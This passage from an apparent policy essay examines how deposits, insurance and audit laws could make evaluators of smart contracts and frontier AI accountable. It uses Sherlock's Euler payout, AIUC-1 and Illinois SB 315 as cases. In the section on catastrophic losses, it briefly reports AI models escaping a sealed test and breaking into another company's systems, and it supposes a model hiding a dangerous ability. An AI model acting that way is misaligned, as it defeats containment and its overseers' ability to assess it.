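A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically holds and moves money, for example to take deposits and make loans. The code is usually public, so a thief who spots a flaw can sometimes empty the program within minutes. Developers therefore hire outside experts to look for flaws before launch. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) puts the cost of an audit at $5,000 to more than $50,000, depending on how complex the code is. The developer normally chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest.

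The auditing company Sherlock kept a pool of deposits to cover part of the loss if a thief exploited a flaw its reviewers had missed. Reviewing code takes expert judgement, as testing an AI model does, so Sherlock's arrangement is the closest existing test of whether a deposit can back a technical evaluation.

### Why a missed flaw is easy to price

When a thief robs a smart contract, the public ledger records the amount, the time and the function that released the money. An audit report normally names the version of the code that the auditor read, so outsiders can often work out within days whether the flaw was already there. In the first section's model, d is therefore high for any flaw that someone exploits, though a flaw that no thief finds may never come to light. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which compares four years of audit findings with thefts, notes that people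 still disagree about what counts as a separate incident, how to value assets that are hard to sell, and what caused a loss.

Many thefts also have little to do with the code. Bonuccelli, in *Beyond the Audit*, reports that failures of operational security accounted for two-thirds of the money lost in a sample of 135 hacks. The figure comes from Dedaub, which sells help with operational security, but it is a useful warning about how much a code review leaves out. In October 2026 someone created 19 million tokens of the crypto project THEO, apparently by exploiting a bridge (software that moves tokens between blockchains). Chowdhary (2026), in *THEO hack*, reports that three firms had audited the project. Before any of them could fairly lose a deposit, someone would have to establish whether the faulty part was in the code that firm had agreed to check.

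### Whose money was in the pool

In Sherlock's system, projects paid a yearly premium and could file a claim if a thief exploited code that Sherlock had reviewed. Reviewers looked for flaws in the code before launch. Outside investors, called stakers, deposited USDC (a token designed to stay worth one dollar) in a shared pool that paid the claims.

In an early planning model, Sherlock assumed an average premium of 2% of the amount covered per year, with 80% going to the stakers and 20% to the security team. On those terms, $5 million of cover would cost a project $100,000 a year, of which the stakers would get $80,000. Sherlock locked up the stakers' money for six months and aimed to pay them 10% a year in USDC, plus another 10% in its own token. They could lose up to half their deposit on a single exploit.

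Most of the people risking deposits were therefore not the ones reading the code. A reviewer who missed a flaw might lose reputation and future work, but did not have to put up a deposit. The arrangement worked more like insurance, and would make reviewers more careful only if investors left or demanded higher returns when reviews were poor. Investors who cannot read code have trouble judging the quality of a review before a hack. Under Sherlock's *Payout Flow*, only stakers still locked in when a claim was paid shared the loss, so a staker whose lock-up ended between the hack and the payout could withdraw their full deposit.

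A committee that included Sherlock's own team ruled first on claims, and a project that disagreed could appeal to the token-holders of UMA, who also settle Polymarket's disputes. Sherlock covered only named contracts at one version of the code, as in its 2022 agreement with the project Rage Trade. No single policy was meant to exceed half the pool, but Exponential's *Sherlock*, a guide for investors, warned that all the policies together could exceed the whole pool. In 2022 Sherlock was covering about $35 million, roughly three times what the pool held that December. Sherlock had not received a claim in its first year or so.

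### The Euler hack

Euler was a lending program that required borrowers to hold enough collateral to cover their debts. A reviewer called WatchPug examined its code for Sherlock in July 2022, according to the data site CryptoRank. An upgrade known as EIP-14 added a function that let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves. Veridise, a code-auditing firm, explains that every other function that moved users' funds checked whether the user could still cover their debts, but the new one did not.

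On 13 March 2023 an attacker took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker used it to build up a large deposit and a large debt on Euler, then donated so much of the deposit that the account owed more than it held. Euler offered a discount of up to 20% to anyone who took over a failing loan, so at the full discount, taking on $80 of debt brought $100 of collateral. The attacker used a second account to do this, withdrew the collateral and left behind debts that nobody would repay. Euler lost about $197 million.

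Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock accepted responsibility for missing the flaw in its review of EIP-14. Sherlock agreed to a $4.5 million claim and had paid $3.3 million by the next day, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). By comparison, EY's settlement over NMC Health took almost six years. Euler had used six auditors, but one, Omniscia, said it had never reviewed the flawed code.

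The payment was fast but small, at about 2.3% of the loss. Sherlock covered Euler for up to $7 million, but another limit, tied to the size of the staking pool, reduced the claim. The stakers did not pay all of it, because Sherlock had passed part of its risk to Nexus Mutual, a member-owned alternative to an insurer that operates on Ethereum. According to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*, its members rejected Sherlock's first request because it left out a $500,000 deductible, then paid $1 million, a quarter of the $4 million left after the deductible. Euler recorded receiving about $3.4 million in USDC and $1 million in another dollar token, so the stakers' share was probably about $3.4 million.

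The hacker then gave most of the money back. By 4 April Euler had everything it expected to recover, according to The Block's *Euler hacker returns $31 million, marking end to ‘recoverable funds’* (2023). Euler kept Sherlock's payment in the fund for its users. Once ordinary depositors had been repaid in full, any surplus would go to users who had missed out on trading profits while Euler was shut. Nexus Mutual had also paid nine Euler users directly, and eight of them agreed to its request for a refund. Insurers usually want their money back when a loss is recovered, but a deposit meant to punish careless reviews should stay forfeited, because the flaw was just as serious even though the thief returned the money.

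### A third of the pool lost on a loan

Sherlock could have paid Euler more if it had not already lost much of its staking pool on a loan. It invested stakers' deposits to earn them extra returns, and in August 2022 it put $5 million into a lending pool on Maple Finance, a platform for loans to crypto firms. Sherlock's *Staking Pool Loss Due to Maple Deposit* (2022) reports that the trading firm Orthogonal accounted for 14% of the Maple pool's loans the day after the deposit and about 82% by early December. Orthogonal had lost money when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November, and it could not repay its loans.

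Sherlock wanted to withdraw after FTX failed, but a 90-day lock-up prevented it. It had also planned to spread $20 million across four investments but raised only about $11.5 million, so the Maple deposit made up more than 40% of its staking pool. Sherlock expected to lose about $4 million, roughly a third of the stakers' capital, and told stakers it could not compensate them and stay in business. CoinDesk's *Crypto Audit Platform Sherlock Expects $4M Loss From Troubled Loans* (2022) puts total defaults in the Maple pool at $31 million.

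If Euler's claim was limited to half the staking pool, the pool held about $9 million in March 2023. With the missing $4 million still in the pool, the limit would have been $2 million higher. A bad loan therefore probably reduced Euler's compensation for a bad audit by up to $2 million. Blockworks' *Nexus Mutual Loses Millions in Maple Finance Credit Pool* reports that Nexus Mutual, the backup for some of Sherlock's claims, had also lost money on Maple.

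Sherlock had also invested some of the pool through Euler, the client whose code it was covering. In July 2022 an outside researcher showed that an attacker could exploit this connection, although the attack would have required locking up more than $2 million for six months and borrowing over $1 billion in flash loans. Sherlock paid the researcher $250,000. A failure at Euler could have both triggered a claim and reduced the money available to pay it. An AI evaluator's deposit would be safer in cash or short-term government debt, and should never be held in the developer's shares.

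### Smaller limits and more conditions

After the hack, Sherlock raised its prices twice within a few months, according to Nexus Mutual's *Introducing Sherlock*. It also excluded from cover any flaw that the project had acknowledged but not fixed. The maximum cover fell over the following years, as shown by an early Euler announcement, Nexus Mutual's *About the Sherlock category* and an older version of Sherlock's terms.

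| Period | Most that Sherlock would cover | How a project got it |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's launch | $10 million | By paying a premium |
| March 2023 | $7 million for Euler, though the pool's size allowed only $4.5 million | By paying a premium |
| After the hack | $5 million per audit, with $2 million in a common package | Together with an audit |
| Later | $500,000 | Included with every audit |
| 2026 | $500,000 | For an extra fee, if Sherlock approves the code |

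The 2026 product, Sherlock Shield, covers only the audited contracts for a set period, and Sherlock does not guarantee a payout. The coverage limit falls as the audit finds more flaws. Sherlock publishes the formula, which adds five points for each serious flaw and one for each moderate flaw, then multiplies the total by a figure that depends on the type of audit. For example, a private audit has a multiplier of 1.5, so if it finds two serious flaws and three moderate ones, the score is 13 × 1.5 = 19.5 and the limit is $10,000. Code with no serious or moderate flaws qualifies for the full $500,000, while the worst code gets $1,000.

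This is reasonable if code with many known flaws probably has more that nobody has found. It also gives Sherlock a reason to be strict, since every flaw it reports reduces what it might have to pay. But the projects whose users most need cover get almost none, and a client that wants more cover has a reason to argue that a serious flaw is only moderate.

It is unclear how much money now backs the promise. At one point after these changes, Exponential's *Sherlock USD Staking* listed the staking pool at $0.3 million. With a limit of half the pool, a single exploit could have taken at most $150,000 from it. In October 2026, Sherlock's documentation index listed a deprecation notice for the first two versions of its system, including the one that had paid Euler. Sherlock now describes itself as "not an insurance company" and warns that funds may not be available even within a stated limit.

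### Paying for each flaw found

An audit contest puts much less of the reviewers' money at risk. Many independent researchers examine the same code for a fixed period, and the developer pays those who find valid flaws, while the rest lose only their time. For one of its later contests, Euler offered a main prize pool of $1.15 million through the platform Cantina, plus $100,000 for formal verification, which means using mathematical proof to check the code. That was more than 20 times the cost of many ordinary audits.

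When several people report the same flaw, they usually share the reward, so a researcher earns the most for a flaw that everyone else has missed. UMA's voters have the opposite incentive, because they lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority. Contests also need judges to reject false alarms and decide how serious each flaw is, but a researcher can often prove a flaw by demonstrating the attack. Sherlock, which ran contests alongside its own reviews, said that one contest found three critical flaws in an upgrade to the blockchain Optimism that six earlier audits had missed. That result is promising, but a company advertising its contests will naturally pick its best example.

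In Bova and colleagues' model, rewards for catching unsafe AI companies failed because a careful auditor had nobody to catch. Contests partly avoid this problem because the code already exists when the researchers arrive and the developer wants them to find its flaws. A theft within days of launch can destroy a smart-contract developer's business. An AI developer has less reason to want bad news when most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. It may also be unwilling to give hundreds of strangers access to a model before release.

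An auditor could instead promise to forfeit its fee if it misses a serious flaw, but this would put little of its own money at risk. With the first section's illustrative figures, careful work prevents a miss in one audit out of 20. Even if every missed flaw came to light, the threat of losing a $50,000 fee would justify only $2,500 of extra work. Forfeiting fees would work better alongside other penalties, such as losing future clients.

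### Do covered projects suffer fewer hacks?

No published study seems to compare the hack rates of covered and uncovered code. The closest figures are for audits in general. A different paper called *SoK*, a 2022 survey of attacks on blockchain finance, looked at 776 projects on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%).

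Audits probably explain some of this gap, but careful developers are more likely to pay for an audit and more likely to write good code, test it and protect their passwords. Other differences could make audits look less effective than they are, because projects that hold more money attract more thieves and can better afford an audit. The comparison also counts a project as audited even if the attacker exploited a part that no auditor had checked.

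A similar comparison for Sherlock would need far more projects than it is likely to have covered. If 4% of uncovered projects were attacked and coverage halved that rate, researchers would need about 1,100 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sherlock also chooses which projects to cover, and its current formula gives the highest coverage limits to code in which it found the fewest flaws, so covered code would probably suffer fewer hacks even if having money at stake made nobody more careful.

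## Insurers as evaluators: from fire underwriters to AI coverage

Sherlock's stakers paid when a reviewer missed a flaw, but most of them could not read code and did not choose the reviewers. An insurance company can do both. If it has promised to pay for the harm a product causes, it can hire an evaluator to find out how dangerous the product is. The evaluator still depends on the insurer for its pay, but the insurer loses money if the report is too lenient. The insurer doesn't want false alarms either, because they would lead it to charge too much and lose customers.

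### Underwriters Laboratories

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago used electric light on a scale few people had seen, and fire insurers worried about the wiring. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, inspected it for them. In 1894 he opened a small laboratory with their backing, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Because the insurers paid for fire damage, they wanted to know which wires and switches caused fires, and they stood to lose money if the laboratory passed dangerous products.

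As demand grew, UL charged manufacturers for tests and for the labels on approved products. By about 1917 these fees covered its costs, and the insurers stopped subsidising it. UL then depended on income from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which is the same conflict of interest that accountants and rating agencies have with their clients.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that UL still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure. They look for safe products, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. Weil thinks this would fail for frontier AI because much of the risk falls on people who never chose to use the system.

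Buyers' preferences are probably only part of the explanation. Insurers, city inspectors and large shops kept insisting on UL's mark, and a manufacturer that disliked a strict result had few alternatives. Many American workplace-safety rules accepted only UL or one insurer-owned laboratory until 1988. UL also inspected factories without warning. Even so, the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a circuit-breaker maker, disclosed in 1980 that the company had obtained UL approvals through deceptive practices.

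### Financial statement insurance

In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed making insurers responsible for hiring the auditors of company accounts. Under his scheme, called financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover that compensated its investors for losses caused by false accounts. It would work in four steps:

1. An insurer examines the company and offers a maximum amount of cover at a certain premium.
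2. Shareholders vote on how much cover to buy, and may choose none.
3. The company publishes the amount of cover and the premium.
4. The insurer chooses and pays the auditor, and the cover takes effect only if the auditor approves the accounts.

Investors would learn from the published premium how risky the insurer thinks a company's accounts are, which a standard audit report does not show. Suppose two companies each buy $100 million of cover, and one pays $200,000 while the other pays $2 million. Both may receive the same clean opinion, but investors can see that the insurer thinks the second company is about ten times as risky. Managers could lower the premium by improving their accounts, and a company that bought no cover would have to explain why.

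No insurer seems to have sold such a policy. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public regulator for the auditors of listed companies and put independent directors in charge of hiring those auditors. This removed much of the pressure for a more radical change. Companies also had little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily. A company with doubtful accounts would not want to publish a high premium, and one with sound accounts would be paying for something its competitors did without. Insurers would have had trouble estimating the losses, which could also be far more than one policy could cover, as when Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars.

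A voluntary scheme for AI would probably face the same problem, since the riskiest developers would be the least willing to publish a price for their risk.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil wants American law to require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance. He criticises proposals for the government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers. Two examples are the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, and California's SB 813.

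Weil argues that developers would choose and pay their IVOs, so the IVOs would compete to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil points out that officials would then have to second-guess technical judgements, and the main argument for IVOs is that governments lack the expertise to do this.

An insurer would lose money by judging a developer too leniently. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent evaluator. It would also have a reason to keep watching the developer while the policy ran, and could make further cover depend on the developer fixing problems. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil compares this arrangement with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate the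 safety of cars. The institute can buy a car from a dealer, but an insurer would need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased AI model.

Coverage has to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. Weil argues that a legal requirement would put the insurer's capital behind some of those damages. If a developer could not afford the premium, it would have to become safer or change its plans.

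Weil argues that insurers could cover AI disasters without a record of past ones, as they did with satellite launches and nuclear reactors. They could base prices on a model's abilities, its safety tests and the way the developer uses it, and charge more when the evidence was limited, so developers would save money by being easier to evaluate. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run.

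Using insurers as evaluators would solve one problem raised in the first section, that an auditor that finds its own mistake after publishing a report has a reason to hide it. An insurer that discovers a fault during a policy saves money if the developer fixes it before anyone is hurt. The insurer may still prefer that the developer fix it quietly, since publicity can attract lawsuits.

The developer would still choose its insurer, and an insurer can underprice a rare risk for years before it pays a claim. Suppose a $500 million policy has a 1% chance each year of paying out in full, for an average cost of $5 million a year. An insurer that charges $3 million a year to win the business has a 90% chance of collecting $30 million over ten years without paying a claim. The managers who set the price may have left before it turns out to be too low.

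The insurer also has a financial stake only in harm for which its client is legally liable. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability to a business customer at the fees from the previous 12 months. Other leading developers offer similar terms. If a faulty model costs a hospital far more than that, the developer's insurer pays little of it. But these contracts do not bind outsiders, who are the people Weil is most concerned about.

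### When the loss is too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance would do little about extreme catastrophes. He puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion and says an AI disaster could be as expensive. No insurer could pay such a claim, so he concedes that for these risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

An illustrative policy with a $1 billion limit shows how little a catastrophe would affect the premium:

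| Risk in one year | Average cost to society | Average cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a $500 million loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss | $1 billion | $1 million |

A safety measure that halved the risk of the catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. The insurer would still have more at stake than an auditor who could lose only a fee, so Weil's concession goes slightly too far. But the insurer would have almost no financial reason to pay for expensive tests that could reveal only the larger danger.

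Weil therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Liability for false assessments would be hard to enforce. An insurer's estimate that a disaster had a one in 1,000 chance of happening might have been reasonable even if the disaster happened the next year. A claimant would probably have to show that the insurer had ignored evidence in its own files. After a catastrophe, the insurer might have no money left to pay the claimant.

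Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster that almost happened. This would let courts act while the developer can still pay. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them themselves.

Insurance could also reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Weil argues that better security, containment and monitoring prevent both ordinary losses and disasters. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An insurer worried about an ordinary hacking claim would want better containment, which would also help against a more dangerous escape. This argument is weaker for risks that cause no small losses first, since a model that hid a dangerous ability might produce no claims until it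 used that ability.

### Pooling losses as the nuclear industry does

For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear plants. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. That makes about $16 billion available in total, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond it.

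Companies that share losses have a reason to care about their competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The operators also own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers these grades when setting premiums. In this case, the companies that would pay for an accident supervise the evaluation. They had another strong motive, because a second serious accident could have turned the public against all of them.

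If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion, the pool could cover up to $50 billion. That is far more than one developer's insurance, but only 0.3% of Weil's $16 trillion. Developers would also be reluctant to let competitors inspect their models. Pooling would give each developer a reason to report a careless rival before an accident. After an accident, however, all five would save money if nobody could prove that a model had caused the harm, so they would have a reason to protect one another.

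CSIS notes that nuclear plants are also easier to insure than AI. The United States has about 100 commercial reactors at known sites, all under one federal regulator, and an accident happens at a single site. Thousands of companies in different industries may use the same AI model, so one defect could cause losses at all of them at once. A law would have to define which losses counted as one accident and set how much the companies using the model should pay. CSIS prefers a federal programme that would cover the largest AI losses after insurers had paid a set amount, as the government already does for terrorism.

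### AI certificates with insurance attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, is the closest current equivalent to the early UL. It tests AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and bases the price and availability of insurance on the results, Insurance Journal (2025) reported at the company's launch. The tests try to make an agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) gives examples of losses that a policy could cover, such as a sales agent exposing customers' personal details or an assistant giving out wrong tax information. These are ordinary business losses rather than the disasters that worry Weil.

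AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited auditor such as the accounting firm Schellman collects evidence about the company's procedures. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate still chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, so it can look for an undemanding auditor or leave out its riskiest product.

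AIUC's founders answer this criticism by saying that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. Whether they would depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the AI security firm Mindgard, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. Partners, reportedly including Beazley, issue the policies and pay claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns a commission.

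In a hypothetical example, a company buys $50 million of cover for its AI agent at $1 million a year, and AIUC keeps 20% of the premium. If the agent causes a loss that uses up the whole policy, the insurer pays $50 million. AIUC loses $200,000 a year in commission if the customer leaves, and much more if the insurer stops working with it. AIUC's contract might make it share some of the losses, but if Mindgard is right, AIUC mainly risks losing future business, as an auditor does. The insurer has far more to lose, so it needs to check AIUC's tests for itself.

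The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to buy a policy backed by the certificate, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. Its announcement does not name the insurer or give the policy's limits and exclusions. In August 2026, one of KPMG's AI products earned the certificate after more than 900 tests (KPMG, 2026). The products are different, so more tests do not necessarily mean a stricter assessment, but a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot easily tell how thorough each assessment was.

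In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm checks how a company protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that it includes new technical tests every quarter. Desai's firm sells these assessments, but she warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. The joint offering does not include insurance, so a company that wants cover must buy it separately. The accounting firm could be sued for negligence over a careless report, but it does not promise to pay for harm caused by the agent.

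### Armilla and Munich Re

Armilla, another start-up that assesses AI models, sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policies cover legal costs and damages when an AI system fails to work as intended, including when it makes things up. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* names Chaucer as one of the insurers. As with AIUC, Armilla judges the risk, but the insurers pay most of any claim.

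The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a more easily measured kind of cover since 2018. It agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the AI system does worse. For a tool that screens mortgage applications, the target might be mistakes in no more than 5% of cases. Munich Re evaluated such a tool before insuring its performance, so the same company judged the system and risked its own money.

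| Product | Who tests | Who pays for a loss | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance linked to AIUC-1 | AIUC, with an auditor collecting evidence | Reportedly a partner insurer | Up to $50 million |
| AICPA and AIUC joint offering | AIUC and an accounting firm | Nobody, unless the customer buys insurance | None |
| Armilla | Armilla | Underwriters at Lloyd's | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | Munich Re | Munich Re | Set in each contract |

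Munich Re's cover resembles the accuracy pay in Gujarat because in both, the parties agree on a measurement before anyone has a reason to dispute it. A familiar drawback is that a policy covering only the overall error rate would pay nothing if a mortgage tool stayed within its 5% limit but made most of its mistakes about one group of applicants.

None of these products has a well-documented public record of claims. Until insurers publish claims data, outsiders cannot tell whether agents that scored well caused fewer losses, or how often exclusions prevented payment.

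### Other insurers are leaving AI out

Most businesses have general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, and insurers now want to limit that accidental cover. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked for such exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. Other insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to use it.

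Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. AI losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical loss on which to base a premium. They often do not know which models a customer uses or how. Thousands of customers, even careful ones, might also suffer losses at the same time because they rely on the same model.

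The retreat from AI cover is uneven. The law firm Fenwick says that policies covering hacking and data breaches remain the most stable source of cover for AI risks. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. In September it extended this cover to its intellectual-property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

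The largest developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance for Weil's plan. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its copyright settlement, and the company told investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive would defeat Weil's purpose, because the developer would again be choosing and paying its own evaluator. A compulsory scheme would have to require developers to buy enough cover from outside insurers.

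Like auditors, insurers can refuse risky clients and narrow the scope of their work, which they do by excluding certain harms from a policy. If a law made insurance compulsory but allowed broad exclusions, a developer could hold a valid policy that paid for almost nothing. But if the law banned exclusions, insurers might stop offering policies. Lawmakers would have to list the harms that every policy must cover, and possibly provide public insurance when no private company would sell it.

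Some of the exclusions apply to professional-liability policies, which pay when a firm gives bad advice. An AI evaluator's policy might therefore not cover a missed fault in an AI system, the mistake the evaluator is most likely to make.

### Insurance does not always reduce losses

Insurance made steam boilers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered and spent much of its premium income on these inspections. An inspector could find a cracked plate before the boiler burst, and preventing one explosion saved enough money to pay for many visits. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often regulate risky behaviour better than governments, because they have the information and a direct financial interest.

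Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, are more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers have limited ability and incentive to reduce risk. An insurer can charge a dangerous client more. If it spends money teaching the client to be safer, the client can take its lower risk to a competitor, and if it imposes strict conditions, the client may leave. Insurance also gives the client less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage.

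Insurance for company directors supports their argument. It pays many of the claims that shareholders bring after an accounting scandal, so insurers have a reason to prevent fraud. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their clients were run. Insurers charged riskier companies somewhat more, but the difference was probably too small to change how managers behaved.

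The record of cyber insurance is also disappointing. A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Their ransom payments may even have helped finance more attacks. Insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began to require a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication). Large claims can therefore make insurers demand more from their clients, but in this case the victims had already suffered the losses.

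An insurer also has less reason to check a customer's answers in advance if it can cancel the policy later. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the customer had claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems but used it only on its firewall. The customer agreed to give up the policy.

An AI insurer could likewise accept a developer's description of its safeguards, collect premiums for years and investigate only after a disaster. Many American states limit an insurer's right to cancel compulsory car insurance after an accident if that would leave an injured third party unpaid. Under a similar rule for AI, the insurer would have to pay the victims first and could then try to recover the money from the developer. That would give it a strong reason to hire a good evaluator before selling the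 policy.

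## American AI audit laws and bills of 2026: who can sue the auditor

The American AI audit laws and bills of 2026 rely on auditors hired by the developer and put very little of the auditors' money at risk, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer loses money. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers, and California created a register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license auditors and protect them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. None of these measures requires an auditor to carry insurance or post a bond, although the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance.

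### Who hires the auditor and what a false report costs

The FRONTIER Act would create two separate checks. A compliance auditor would examine each year whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. A federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. California also uses the term IVO, but developers there do not have to hire one.

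| Auditor | Who selects and pays | Barred ties and fees | Penalty for a false report | Immunity, insurance or bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill): IVO | Developer selects; payment not specified | Left to regulations, which must ensure independence from the AI industry | Loss of licence, no fine | Immunity from most suits over catastrophes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): compliance auditor | Developer | A financial interest either way; fees that depend on the result | None | None |
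| Illinois SB 315 (law): annual auditor | Developer | A financial interest either way; fees that depend on the result | None | None |
| California SB 813 (law): IVO | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Control by the developer; fees that depend on the result | Suspension or loss of the state's designation | None |
| California AB 1405 (law): registered auditor | Normally the audited company | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | None |

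"None" means that the text itself sets no penalty or protection. General laws on fraud and negligence still apply. The fines in these texts fall on developers, so an auditor that invented its results would face no fine under either the Illinois text or the FRONTIER Act. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping its audit and up to $3 million for each later violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for every day the violation continues.

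All five arrangements let the developer choose its auditor. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law with stronger independence requirements, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company and no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's view of the risk. It could not disclose confidential information, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what it published.

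Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Neither state adopted this, and the FRONTIER Act does not provide for it. The committee's list of the proposal's parts includes a possible licensing system, but no insurance, bond or fine for an evaluator whose evaluation is wrong.

### Illinois regulates the developer, not its auditor

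Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The state senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

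The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, including by following its own safety framework.

Whether a developer followed its own framework is a much narrower question than whether its model is safe, so the legislature has in effect narrowed the audit's scope on the auditor's behalf. A developer with a weak framework can honestly pass. If its model later helps someone build a weapon, the auditor can reply that it only confirmed that the developer had followed its framework.

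Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which gives nobody else a new right to sue but leaves existing rights and remedies in place. A person harmed after a careless audit would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. As with audits of company accounts, the result might depend on whom the report was for. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which supports the argument that the audit is meant to protect the public. But a court could follow the reasoning in *Caparo* and decide that the audit exists only to help the state supervise developers.

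A separate Illinois statute protects licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people other than their clients, so an accounting firm might be harder to sue over an AI audit than a nonprofit evaluator doing the same work.

The state will also have trouble spotting a bad audit. It receives the redacted report, and the developer may keep its redactions even when the state requests the report. The act does not provide for a register of auditors, inspections of their work or a second team to repeat their tests, so the chance of catching a careless auditor (d in the first section's model) would probably be low. The act bans developers from making materially false statements about their compliance, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer innocently publishes a careless auditor's clean report, the Attorney General may be able to fine the developer for breaking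 its framework, but can't fine anyone for the false report.

### How California dropped its shield for developers

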